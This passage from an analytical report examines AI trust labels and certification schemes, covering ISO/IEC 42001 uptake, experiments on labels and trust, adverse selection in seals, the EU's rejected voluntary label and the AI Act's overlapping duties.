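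Customer demand best fits the pattern of firms adopting ISO/IEC 42001 but staying away from most other schemes. CEPA thinks the certificate is valuable because it gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI. Explore Agentic reports that procurement teams began asking for AI-specific certification in late 2024, and that questions about ISO/IEC 42001 are now standard in regulated industries and European procurement. It gives no examples of tenders that include these requests, so its account still needs checking.

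Businesses do seem anxious about AI. In a KPMG survey, 82% of Canadian business leaders said that concerns about data security, privacy and risk were making them pause or slow parts of their AI plans. A supplier that can ease those concerns may close a sale sooner. But the survey only measured concern, and KPMG sells advice to companies that have it.

SOC 2, an American auditing standard for how well service companies protect customer data, is a precedent. No law required it, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how it became effectively compulsory when large buyers began to demand such audits from their suppliers. Jose Bishop, who runs the certification company A Good Certification Group, complained to IT Brief Australia that businesses have long seen certification as something they need to stay competitive. He would prefer them to value it for improving how they manage risk. Since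 he sells audits himself, his complaint is decent evidence that commercial pressure drives much of the demand for certification.

Alongside its accreditation, BSI reported that 26% of business leaders said their organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. The figure presumably comes from the polling for BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025), which covered more than 850 leaders in eight countries. "Taking steps" could mean almost anything, but a quarter of firms would far outnumber the few hundred certificates. A firm can use the standard as a guide without paying an auditor, and it has little reason to seek certification until a customer asks for proof.

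The ISO name probably helped too. Corporate buyers already know ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, so they can easily add ISO/IEC 42001 to a supplier questionnaire. Each buyer would have needed an explanation of a Maltese certificate or a new German label.

The ratings that Papakonstantinou and colleagues gave to existing schemes seem at first to contradict this.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | Swiss Digital Trust Label |
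|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of real-world impact | None | Partial | Partial |
| Measurement | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Coverage of the life cycle | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Signal to the market | None | Partial | Strong |

One assessment gave ISO/IEC 42001 the lowest possible rating as a market signal, while CEPA calls it "AI's first global trust mark". They disagree mostly because they have different markets in mind. The Swiss label is meant for ordinary users, who would learn nothing from a management-system certificate. A procurement department, however, may be satisfied with a familiar certificate that helps justify its choice of supplier. If so, ISO/IEC 42001 has done well despite providing the weakest information about products because the buyers who request it aren't looking for that information.

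This would also explain how ISO/IEC 42001 avoided the problem of unsettled criteria. The standard sets no acceptable level of bias or error. Auditors instead check whether the firm has a process for dealing with such questions, and they have decades of experience in checking processes. Unsettled criteria therefore remain a plausible reason why certificates for individual systems struggled, but they don't prevent every kind of AI certification.

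Fear of disclosure could also explain why most firms avoided other schemes but adopted ISO/IEC 42001, although nobody has shown that it influenced many decisions. Outsiders can see the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but not the weaknesses the auditor found. VDE's label would show a poor fairness grade on the product, where competitors could see it, so a cautious legal department would much prefer the ISO certificate.

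Waiting for the AI Act looks weaker as a general explanation for why firms stayed away. Firms got ISO/IEC 42001 certificates while the EU was postponing the Act's main requirements, even though the certificate doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does. For some companies, the uncertainty may have been a reason to get certified. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that rigid rules like the AI Act struggle to keep pace with the technology, while standards gave his company a structure for managing risk, security and privacy. Waiting makes more sense for certificates that test the same things in a product as the law will, and Synthesia's experience provides little evidence about those.

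Timing complicates all of these comparisons. Malta opened its scheme in 2020, when ChatGPT didn't exist and far fewer companies were buying AI. ISO/IEC 42001 arrived a year after ChatGPT, when nearly every large company was deciding what to do about AI. Perhaps any competent certificate would have found customers in 2024. Customer numbers from schemes that assess individual systems and were open at the same time, such as IEEE's CertifAIEd and TÜV AUSTRIA's TRUSTED AI, would help test this. If those schemes also have hundreds of certified customers, the growth of the AI market would explain most of ISO/IEC 42001's success, but if they have only a handful, the standard probably succeeded because of its familiar name and broad scope.

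## Whether labels and certificates work

A label that works should raise people's trust in an AI system, but only when the system deserves it, and should lead firms to build better systems. There is good evidence only that labels raise trust. In most experiments, people said they trusted an AI system somewhat more when it had a label, but a label would probably have had the same effect on a bad system. In a well-known study of website seals, the sites with a seal were less trustworthy than those without. None of these studies compared certified and uncertified AI systems to see which made fewer mistakes.

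### Experiments in which labels raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested the Swiss Digital Trust Label as a label for AI. Outside auditors check a service against the label's 35 criteria, and a committee of auditing experts reviews their report. Successful applicants get the label for three years, with two audits during that time.

The main study was a survey of 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each picked one everyday use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one with higher stakes (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the label and rated the same AI again, supposing it had the label.

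| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Without label | With label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

The published effect sizes range from 0.27 to 0.51, which the researchers call small to medium. They were calculated by dividing the average gain by how much the gain varied from person to person. Dividing instead by the variation in the first ratings, which makes the results easier to compare with studies that use separate groups, gives about 0.2 to 0.3. But hiring stood out, with willingness to use the AI rising from 36 to 64 among the 66 people who chose it, compared with a rise from 75 to 80 for price comparison.

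The survey had no control group, which is a serious weakness. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading about a trust label, so many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. A second group that rated the AI twice without reading about a label would have shown how much of the gain came from the label. The label's owner also paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards recruiting participants, although the researchers say they worked independently of it.

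*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that avoid this problem by telling only some participants that an AI system had a label for trustworthy AI. The systems were fictional, such as "MyJob", which decides who gets a job interview. All participants rated, on seven-point scales, how competent and caring the system seemed and whether they would use it.

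| Experiment and label | Participants | Gain in trust in competence | Gain in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, simple label | 128 volunteers | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 2, simple label | 232 volunteers, in three groups | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| 2, label listing the EU's seven requirements | The same 232 | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 3, label listing the seven requirements | 846 people, representative of the UK | 0.79 | 0.64 |

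The third experiment is by far the best guide to the general public. The first two recruited volunteers through social media and direct messages, and these volunteers lived mostly in Germany and had an average age of about 28. The third used a broader sample, and the gain in intention to use from the detailed label fell from 2.46 points to 0.64. That is still a respectable effect, with a standardized difference between groups of a bit over 0.4.

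Even 0.64 may be too high for real products, because the comparison group in the third experiment read that the system "has not received a certification label". A company without a certificate would normally not mention that it lacks one.

### Why other experiments found less

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment on seals for AI systems. The seals generally made no difference to participants' trust, but trust rose among those who trusted the institution issuing the seal.

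This probably explains much of the disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from the EU's expert group, so participants had little reason to doubt it. Someone who sees an unfamiliar logo at the bottom of a web page has no such explanation. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of a well-known label than of a new one.

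*Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* reports similar results from a hiring experiment with 180 people. They were less attracted to an organisation that used AI rather than human interviewers, partly because the procedure seemed less fair. How much certification could help depended on how trustworthy they found the label.

How much people trust a system beforehand may also matter. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a "trust tipping point", beyond which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system enough. The Swiss results fit this idea, since the gains were largest for the uses that people trusted least at the start. De Almeida and colleagues found no difference between high and low stakes, but this was a weak test of the idea because, without a label, people rated the competence of the high-stakes systems only about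 a third of a point lower than that of the low-stakes ones.

Labels can also backfire. In an online experiment with 757 people, *Why So Skeptical?* found that consumers who were sceptical of a web seal mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected. Earlier research on seals for online shops is mixed. One study from 2008 found that they didn't increase trust, while another from 2016 found a strong effect that varied with consumers' national and cultural background.

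The surveys on AI labels also asked people what they would do, with nothing at stake. Someone who says they would use a certified hiring tool may not do so when the choice is real. An experiment in which participants chose between real products and paid more for the certified one would be much more convincing.

### Which issuers people prefer

If trust in the issuer matters this much, a scheme's owner needs to know whom people trust. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, surveyed a representative sample of 404 people in Britain. Each person rated how much they would approve of one kind of certifier certifying eight uses of AI, from allocating social housing to setting insurance prices.

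| Certifier | Average approval, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself, against an industry standard | 4.17 |

Only the government's lead over the two lowest-ranked certifiers was statistically significant. That lead came from decisions about health and public safety, and no certifier was a clear favourite for social or financial decisions. The researchers chose Britain partly because people there have little trust in their government, so the preference for a public certifier may be stronger elsewhere. However, the study measured approval of the certifier, not trust in the AI it certifies.

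Respondents to the Swiss survey gave similar answers to an open question about who should award a label. About 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

Firms that pay a commercial certifier for an audit tied for the lowest approval with firms that vouch for themselves, which is awkward for commercial certifiers. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, despite an explanation beforehand. If so, certifiers have to explain to consumers how an independent audit differs from a self-assessment, or consumers will value the audit no more than the much cheaper self-assessment.

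Public approval isn't enough to make a scheme succeed, however, as Malta's government-run certificate shows.

### How professionals read a label

Consumers are only part of the audience for labels, since companies buy much of the AI. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 16 people with a professional or personal interest in AI, most of them developers, engineers or managers. The sample probably leans in favour of labelling, because five interviewees were former colleagues of at least one of the researchers and people who dislike labels had little reason to volunteer.

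The interviewees saw two prototype labels based on the EU's energy label, each describing an image-recognition model. The labels rated measured performance and didn't certify that anyone had audited the models. The model rated A was right 63% of the time and the one rated C 81%, but the A model was faster and used less than half as much energy per image.

Most interviewees liked the labels, mainly for quick comparisons and for explaining choices to customers and managers. Some misread them. One thought the robustness score, which concerned distorted images, meant that the model rarely hallucinated, but these models don't hallucinate. Several didn't notice that the icons were colour-coded until they saw the second label. Experts wanted more detail than a label can hold, and one said he would rather test a model himself.

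The labels also led several interviewees to weigh energy use against accuracy, though hardly anyone had mentioned energy use earlier, when describing what they needed from AI. This suggests that whoever chooses a label's contents has some influence on what buyers care about. A label for hiring software that showed the gap between men and women might get employers to ask about it, even if the label did not increase their trust.

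Opinions on who the issuer should be were less clear than in the consumer studies. Many interviewees wanted a central, independent authority but couldn't say which one. Nearly half worried that an authority could be biased, and one mentioned bribery. Others preferred an open method that anyone could use to check the results. This suits engineers better than people who can't run the tests.

### Trust that a system hasn't earned

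Raising trust in a system is good only if the system deserves that trust. De Almeida and colleagues used fictional systems, so the participants who trusted MyJob more had no way to know whether it was any good. Adding the seven requirements to the label raised trust further, although participants saw no evidence that the system met them. A dishonest firm could presumably get the same benefit by printing the same list on its label.

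Some of the twelve people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Eleven of the twelve understood the security criteria roughly as the label's owner did, but only two had expected what the owner included under "fair user interaction". A person might therefore trust a labelled hiring tool to be fair in a way that the auditors never examined.

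*Certified But Imperfect*, OwnYourAI's summary of a 2026 paper of the same name, describes an online study in which an AI helped 644 people identify bacterial infestations. Before participants used the AI, a certificate raised their trust in it and made them less vigilant. These effects faded once they had worked with it.

The fading is reassuring for tools whose mistakes are easy to see. With hiring software, the lower vigilance might last, because an employer who never meets the rejected applicants gets little feedback on whether rejecting them was a mistake.

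Graded labels have an advantage here because they can lower trust as well as raise it. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label. When the rating was higher, people trusted the product more, were keener to use it and thought it was worth more money. The last result is some evidence that buyers would pay for trustworthy AI if they could recognise it, although nobody in the study had to spend money.

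People judged products without a label about the same as products with a middling one. If a graded label is voluntary, as with VDE's A-to-G rating, a firm with a poor grade therefore does better by hiding it, because buyers will assume the product is average. Only firms with good grades have a reason to show them, so buyers get no warning about the worst products.

If labels became common, buyers might become more suspicious of products without one. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues asked participants to rate a second system that had no label. Participants who had just seen a labelled system rated the second one about 0.3 points lower, for both competence and their willingness to use it, than those who had seen no label. That suspicion would help buyers if the unlabelled products were worse, but it would also penalise a careful ten-person firm that couldn't afford the audit.

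### When the wrong firms seek the seal

The best-known evidence that a seal can mislead comes from a study of website privacy seals. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman used independent data on website safety to compare sites with and without a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

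Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people its maker least wants. A famous online shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown shop with something to hide may gain a lot. If the issuer hardly checks applicants, dubious shops get seals and end up overrepresented among certified shops. This is closely related to Akerlof's lemons problem, except that the certificate, which should have solved the problem, makes it worse.

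An invented example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose there are 1,000 hiring tools on the market, 200 of them made by careless firms. Half of the careless firms apply for a label because they need the credibility, but only a fifth of the careful firms do.

| Share of tools that are careless | With the label | Without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant passes | 38% | 14% |
| The audit rejects 80% of careless applicants | 11% | 22% |

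When every applicant passes, 100 careless tools and 160 careful ones get the label, so a buyer who insists on it is nearly three times as likely to end up with a careless tool. With the stricter audit, only 20 careless tools get through and the label becomes useful. The audit has to reject more than 60% of careless applicants before the label is a good sign. This assumes that careful applicants always pass and that the stricter audit doesn't change who applies. In practice, the stricter audit would probably deter some careless firms, which would make the label more useful.

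Edelman found some evidence that strictness matters. Sites with BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, appeared slightly more trustworthy than sites without it.

Cheap AI labels based on self-assessment are the most exposed to adverse selection. Labels that require an outsider to test the system are much less exposed, since a careless firm has to pay for the test and might fail it. But the test methods leave assessors a lot of freedom, so a firm might look for one who sets lenient limits.

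ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to judge. Its best-known holders are large companies that customers already knew, the opposite of the pattern Edelman described. But a firm with poor products can still pass. If the certificate gets cheaper and more buyers demand it, little-known firms with poor products will have a stronger reason to get it, and certifiers competing for their fees will have a reason to be lenient. So the quality of the early holders is weak evidence about who will hold the certificate in five years.

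Unlike people visiting a website, companies buying AI can ask for the audit's scope, run a trial and write penalties into the contract. This should limit the damage from a bad certificate, at least for qualities that show up in a trial.

Some firms may use a label without applying for it. Scharowski and colleagues point to the CE mark, which some manufacturers put on products that don't meet EU standards. A public register that buyers can search would make this misuse easier to detect.

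### Whether the certificate matches the practice

In a 2021 review, Cihon and colleagues sorted seven certification programmes and proposals into four kinds and rated how well each kind could ensure that a certified firm or system met the criteria. They call any mismatch, whether an undeserved pass or an undeserved failure, "symbol-substance decoupling".

| What the scheme certifies | Feasible? | Certificate matches practice? | Criteria serve the goal? |
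|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, by the firm itself | High | Low | Medium |
| AI systems, by a third party | Medium | High | Medium |
| People | Medium | Low | Low |
| Organisations, by a third party | Medium | High | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement, based on documents, three interviews and research on older certificates. No AI systems had been certified yet, so they couldn't check any against the criteria. For third-party certificates for systems, they rate the match with practice as high in the paper's table but as medium in the text, where they explain that assessment and enforcement can fall short. Medium seems the safer rating, given how much discretion assessors have.

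The high rating for organisations is based on experience, since auditors already know how to check data security and management processes, and firms know what auditors expect. Cihon and colleagues accept that this familiarity can help a firm game the audit, but note that auditors know the tricks too. The complaints about box-ticking in ISO/IEC 27001 audits suggest this was a little optimistic.

Their comments on individual programmes are more useful than the ratings. The Danish seal covered so many topics, from IT security to algorithmic bias, that firms might struggle to comply with all of it and customers to understand what it meant. A Canadian executive course on AI principles lasted two days, which was too short to teach much. The Commission's 2020 plan for high-risk AI relied on existing assessment bodies, which lacked AI expertise at the time and could have issued certificates that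 meant little.

### Whether certification makes products better

The most encouraging evidence comes from outside AI. Cihon and colleagues cite studies finding that companies certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with those practices had better environmental results. They report similar evidence for the ISO 9000 series on quality management.

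ISO/IEC 42001 is the same kind of standard, which is a reason for some optimism. But these are correlations, and companies that were already well run may have been more likely to seek certificates. Some studies also found that firms with higher revenues put standards into practice more thoroughly because they could afford to. Environmental results, such as the weight of a factory's waste, are also often easier to measure than fairness.

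Certification can also improve one thing while making another worse. Cihon and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses more energy because it needs more computing power to meet a performance standard. A study of outcomes would have to look for such side effects as well as for improvement in what the certificate covers.

For AI itself, the closest thing to evidence is the art installation in Graz, which became more accurate after researchers assessed it with the Fraunhofer catalogue. But this was only one system, and the researchers might have improved it nearly as much without a catalogue.

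A convincing study would run, say, fifty certified hiring tools and fifty uncertified ones on the same few thousand CVs, then compare their errors and how they treat different groups. If the certified tools did better, a buyer could reasonably prefer them. But this wouldn't show that certification had improved them, because careful firms may be more likely to apply. To find out whether it had, researchers would have to test tools before their makers applied and again a year later, and do the same for similar tools whose makers never applied.

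Counting incidents would be cheaper but easier to get wrong. A researcher could look up which systems in the public AI Incident Database were certified, but widely used systems generate more reports. Suppose a certified tool with ten million users has ten reported incidents, and an uncertified one with 100,000 users has two. The certified tool has five times as many incidents but only a twentieth as many per user. A fair comparison would therefore need usage figures and would have to allow for journalists paying more attention to well-known companies.

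## The voluntary EU label that was considered before the AI Act

The European Commission considered two official labels for trustworthy AI and created neither. In 2020 it proposed binding rules for high-risk AI and a voluntary label for other AI. In 2021 it assessed a label that would have replaced the binding rules, and rejected it largely because firms with risky systems could choose not to join. That was a good reason, but its reasons for also dropping the more modest 2020 label were weaker.

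### The White Paper and the replies to it

*European Strategy on artificial intelligence* (Gasparotti and Harta, 2020) reports that a voluntary label was the first of three main options in a draft of the European Commission's White Paper on AI that leaked in mid-January 2020. In the White Paper the Commission published on 19 February, the label was only for AI outside the high-risk category.

The legal blog Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2 of 4)* explains that the scheme would be voluntary, but its requirements would bind any supplier that chose to use the "quality label". Mondaq's *European Commission Sets Out Approach On The Future Regulation Of AI* describes one option, which was for these suppliers to sign up to the mandatory requirements for high-risk systems. For example, a music-recommendation service could then have promised the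 same record-keeping as a hiring tool.

The consultation ran until 14 June 2020, according to the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020). A voluntary label for lower-risk AI was considered useful or very useful by 50.5% of respondents, while 34% disagreed. Businesses, public authorities and private citizens were more likely to favour it, and non-governmental organisations were divided. The consultancy PwC thought the label could be useful. Other respondents wanted it backed by strong economic incentives, or warned that food and energy labels had sometimes given buyers false confidence.

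These answers are weak evidence of demand, because a respondent could approve of a label without intending to pay for one. The idea also had political support from ministers in the Council, who called for a voluntary labelling scheme in June 2020.

### A certificate from Parliament and a paper from fourteen governments

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament voted by 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to ask for a law that included a "European certificate of ethical compliance". Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) describes a compulsory assessment of high-risk AI. National authorities would issue the certificate to systems that passed.

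The legal affairs committee had set out the details earlier that month in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). Developers and users of other AI could apply for the same certificate, and an authority would have to assess their systems too. The criteria included non-discrimination, gender equality and environmental sustainability.

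The committee also suggested that public bodies could make the certificate a condition for buying high-risk AI, and that schools should aim to use certified systems. This would have created customers who insisted on a certificate, which most voluntary schemes lacked. A company selling hiring software to city councils, for example, would have had a reason to apply. But the authorities would have needed enough skilled staff to examine every high-risk system in Europe, and clear thresholds for vague criteria such as gender equality.

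*Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, a paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states, proposed a voluntary European label to show citizens, businesses and public bodies which AI to trust. The governments hoped it would encourage companies to do more than the law required and give European firms an advantage over foreign competitors. The paper probably dates from autumn 2020, since DIGITALEUROPE (2020) mentioned on 5 November a "recent" paper on AI by a large group of member states.

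The signatories included France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, but not Germany or Italy. Malta, which already had its own AI certificate, didn't sign either. Besides the label, the signatories supported binding rules for serious risks that existing law didn't cover, as long as high-risk AI remained "the exception rather than the rule".

### How Option 1 would have worked

The European Commission published its impact assessment with the proposed AI Act on 21 April 2021. Option 1 in the assessment was a voluntary label open to AI at any level of risk, with no new binding rules for firms that stayed out. Labelled systems would have had to meet the White Paper's five requirements, which covered data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The data would have had to suit the system's purpose and its use in Europe.

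The requirements came from the 2019 guidelines, but the Commission left out environmental and social well-being because it considered them too vague for a legal act, and privacy because data-protection law already covered it. In the consultation, between 83% and 89% of respondents had rated each of the five requirements as important or very important.

For a company selling hiring software, getting and keeping the label would have gone roughly like this:

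1. The company sets up quality and risk management systems and tests the software.
2. It assesses the software against the five requirements, possibly using ALTAI.
3. It registers its commitment with a national authority, which checks whether it complies.
4. It displays a "Trustworthy AI" label, monitors the software in use and corrects any problems.
5. The authority continues to supervise it, including after software updates.

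If a company falsely claimed to comply, the authority could suspend the label. It could also impose a fine, scaled to the company's size, for serious or repeated cases of misleading information. A minor first offence would bring only a warning or a recommendation.

It isn't clear how thorough the authority's first check would have been. The description of Option 1 includes such a check, but the chapter on costs relies on the company's internal checks, and a later chapter says only that the label might require verification in advance. The Commission expected each country to need one to 25 full-time staff for supervision. A country with one or two could hardly have tested many systems, so the label would probably have depended mostly on companies' own assurances and the threat of a fine.

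The scheme also placed no obligations on customers. The hiring software might let recruiters overrule its rankings, but an employer who bought it wouldn't have to give them time to do so.

### How the label compared with the other options

The Commission compared five options with a baseline of no new EU law on AI. It chose Option 3+, and the AI Act has broadly the same structure.

| Option | Safety and rights | Legal certainty | Enforcement | Single market |
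|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: voluntary label | No better | No better | No better | Partly better |
| 2: separate laws for particular uses | Partly better | Partly better | Partly better | Partly better |
| 3: binding rules for high-risk AI | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| 3+: Option 3 plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI | Better | Better | Better | Much better |
| 4: binding rules for all AI | Much better | Better | Much better | Better |

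Option 4 scored well on protection, but the Commission rejected it as disproportionate because it would have imposed the same costs on harmless systems as on risky ones. Option 1 easily met the cost and proportionality tests, since no firm had to join, but the Commission didn't choose it because it didn't expect the scheme to achieve much.

The main problem with the voluntary label was uptake, because the Commission saw "no guarantee that all or even most of high-risk applications would apply". It thought the label might become common enough to set a standard for the whole market, but called this "by no means certain". It also argued that people trust a legal requirement they can enforce in court more than a voluntary promise, and that some governments would respond to public pressure with their own national laws, which would divide the single market.

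The chapter on costs is more optimistic about uptake. In it, the Commission expected that the label, if it became widely recognised, would attract a larger share of AI systems than the 5% to 15% it considered high-risk, because firms would want the label wherever users' trust mattered, including for many lower-risk systems. This seems to assume that nearly all high-risk systems would join as well, which the Commission doubted elsewhere. Malta's certificate still had no applicants a month later, which supports those doubts.

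### Would the riskiest firms have joined?

The Commission's best argument against relying on a label is an example, in its discussion of innovation, of recruitment software that is profitable only if the provider doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. That provider has no reason to join a voluntary scheme that would make it fix the problem.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 hiring tools, each screening 10,000 applicants a year. Eighty come from careful firms and unfairly reject 1% of applicants, while the other 20 come from careless firms and unfairly reject 10%. Half of the careful firms and none of the careless ones join the labelling scheme. Meeting its requirements halves a tool's unfair rejections.

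| | Unfair rejections a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No label and no law | 28,000 | – |
| Label, but customers don't switch | 26,000 | 7% |
| Label, and a quarter of the careless tools' business moves to labelled tools | 21,250 | 24% |
| Law that every firm obeys | 14,000 | 50% |
| Law that only careful firms obey | 24,000 | 14% |

Most of the harm comes from careless firms, so a label that improves only careful firms can't reduce it much unless it also draws customers away from the careless firms' tools. The Commission recognised that customers might switch but said the size of any shift was uncertain, and there has been too little evidence on buyers since then to estimate it.

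The last row suggests that a law would not necessarily do better. For hiring software, Option 3 also relied on the firm's own checks before sale. It required outside assessment only for AI in products that already needed it and for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in public places. On paper, Option 1 might even have involved a stricter first check, if the authorities had taken their part seriously. The advantage of Option 3 was that a careless firm couldn't opt out, and authorities could order it to withdraw its product.

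The EU was right not to use a voluntary label in place of binding rules, because a firm's willingness to apply for a label is a poor guide to how much harm its system could do.

### Why the Commission didn't do both

But few of the label's prominent supporters had asked for it to replace binding rules. The White Paper, the consultation question and the fourteen governments all combined a label with binding rules of some kind. The Commission considered this combination only as a variant of Option 3+ and rejected it in one paragraph, giving four reasons.

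The first objection was that a label could be "too complex and costly for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). This is odd, because the Commission argues elsewhere in the same document that Option 1 is proportionate for small firms because they would join only if it was worthwhile for them. The objection makes more sense if large customers start demanding the label, since small suppliers would then have little choice but to join.

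The second reason, that people could confuse the label with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry, is more convincing. A shopper who saw a "Trustworthy AI" label on a music app and only a CE mark on a medical device might conclude that the app had met stricter requirements.

The Commission also thought that writing standards for so many kinds of lower-risk AI would take a long time. That was probably right, given how much trouble the existing schemes have had with their criteria. Finally, it said the idea had received "mixed reactions" in the consultation. This fairly describes a 50.5% to 34% split, but it understates the support from governments and Parliament, which the Commission reports directly below.

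The Commission chose voluntary codes of conduct instead of a label. Industry associations would write the codes, and a firm would assess itself before advertising that it followed one. Authorities could treat a false claim as an unfair commercial practice, but the Commission would neither approve the codes nor enforce them.

The Commission seems to have judged the codes more leniently than the label. It admitted it didn't know how many firms would use the codes, yet expected them to increase trust and rated Option 3+ higher than Option 3 for the single market. This was partly fair, because the codes only had to supplement a law, while Option 1 had to work alone. But buyers would have recognised a label more easily than a collection of industry codes, and the label would have had at least some official backing.

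### The case for a label alongside the law

A single official label would have carried the EU's name, so it might have avoided the private schemes' problem of being unknown to buyers. In later surveys, people also tended to prefer a government certifier to a commercial one.

The label could also have helped firms just outside the high-risk category. The Commission pointed out that risk rises gradually, so a system slightly below the legal line may worry customers almost as much as one slightly above it. It expected small, unfamiliar companies to gain more from greater trust in AI than large companies with loyal customers. It also reported that hospitals had been reluctant to use uncertified technology to diagnose COVID from CT scans, which suggests that some professional buyers care about certification. But hospitals are used to buying regulated products, so their reluctance is weak evidence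 of what a retailer would want from a chatbot.

Like Malta's certificate, the label would have needed buyers who asked for it, and Parliament's proposal on public procurement was the most promising way to find them. The Commission could have tested the proposal cheaply by having a few public bodies favour labelled systems in their tenders for a year or two and counting how many suppliers applied for the label.

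## Where the AI Act requires what the schemes certify

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to do most of what the private schemes certify, from managing risks to letting a recruiter overrule a hiring tool. The main difference is that, under the Act, the company selling the system assesses it alone, both for hiring software and for nearly every other use listed as high-risk. A company can reuse much of the evidence from a private assessment, but the private certificate isn't legal proof of compliance with the Act. None of these duties starts before December 2027.

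### The duties and the criteria side by side

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. An employer that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. The table compares the provider's main duties with the closest criteria in the private schemes.

| Duty in the AI Act | What the provider has to do | Closest private criteria |
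|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use | Fraunhofer's risk analysis and objectives |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | VDE's grades for bias analysis; Fraunhofer's measures on data |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Write a technical file and keep it up to date | Fraunhofer's documentation of each measure |
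| Logging (Article 12) | Make the system record events automatically | Malta's "forensic node" |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Tell customers how accurate the system is and where it fails | VDE's transparency grade; IEEE's transparency criteria |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a person understand, overrule and stop the system | Fraunhofer's "autonomy and control"; 62 objectives in the ZHAW scheme |
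| Accuracy, robustness and security (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of each | TÜV AUSTRIA's tests of performance and robustness; Malta's "harness" |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Set written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring and incidents | ISO/IEC 42001 |

This much overlap is no coincidence, since the Commission and most of the schemes started from the same 2019 guidelines.

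The Act also shares the schemes' biggest weakness. Article 9 requires a provider to test its system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but doesn't specify them. One vendor of a CV-screening tool could set a maximum gap of five percentage points between qualified men and qualified women, and another could set ten. Each would have to justify its choice if an authority asked. Still, a vendor that follows the rule can't run the test first and then pick a limit that its tool meets.

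The AI Act is clearly stricter than VDE's label in that a provider has to meet every requirement. Good documentation can't make up for biased data the way it sometimes can under VDE's averages.

### How well the labels matched the draft Act

In late 2023, Adra-e compared its eleven shortlisted schemes with Articles 9 to 15 of the draft AI Act. The EU didn't adopt the final version until June 2024. Two of the project's partners picked out the requirements they thought specific enough to define and measure, including five on risk management and seven on data. The project then looked for these requirements in each scheme.

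| Subject | Schemes that covered it, out of 11 | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9, at least in part | Fraunhofer, Malta, Responsible AI Institute and Germany's mandatory label: at least 3 of 5 requirements |
| Data | 9, at least in part | Fraunhofer and the EU's "Trusted AI" pilot: at least 5 of 7 |
| Documentation | 8, at least in part | No ranking given |
| Logging | 5 | VDE and the Swiss label |
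| Transparency | No total given | Fraunhofer, Open Ethics and Responsible AI Institute: at least 3 of 5 |
| Human oversight | At least 4; 3 appeared not to | IEEE, VDE, Responsible AI Institute and the UK Certificate of Fairness |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | 4 covered several requirements | Malta, VDE, Responsible AI Institute and the Swiss label |

(Adra-e writes "Ethics Label" in several of these places, which appears to mean VDE's label.)

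Nine of the eleven schemes covered at least one of the seven data requirements, but seven of those nine covered only one. Adra-e's description implies that it found between 17 and 21 matches out of a possible 77 (eleven schemes times seven requirements). A company that relied on a typical label to prepare for Article 10 would still have had most of the work to do.

The scores also reflect intentions. The Certificate of Fairness received credit for human oversight although it had no criteria yet, and Germany's mandatory label scored well on risk management although it was only a proposal. The comparison therefore shows fairly well which subjects the labels' designers had in mind, but not how strictly any auditor checked them. It also left out quality management.

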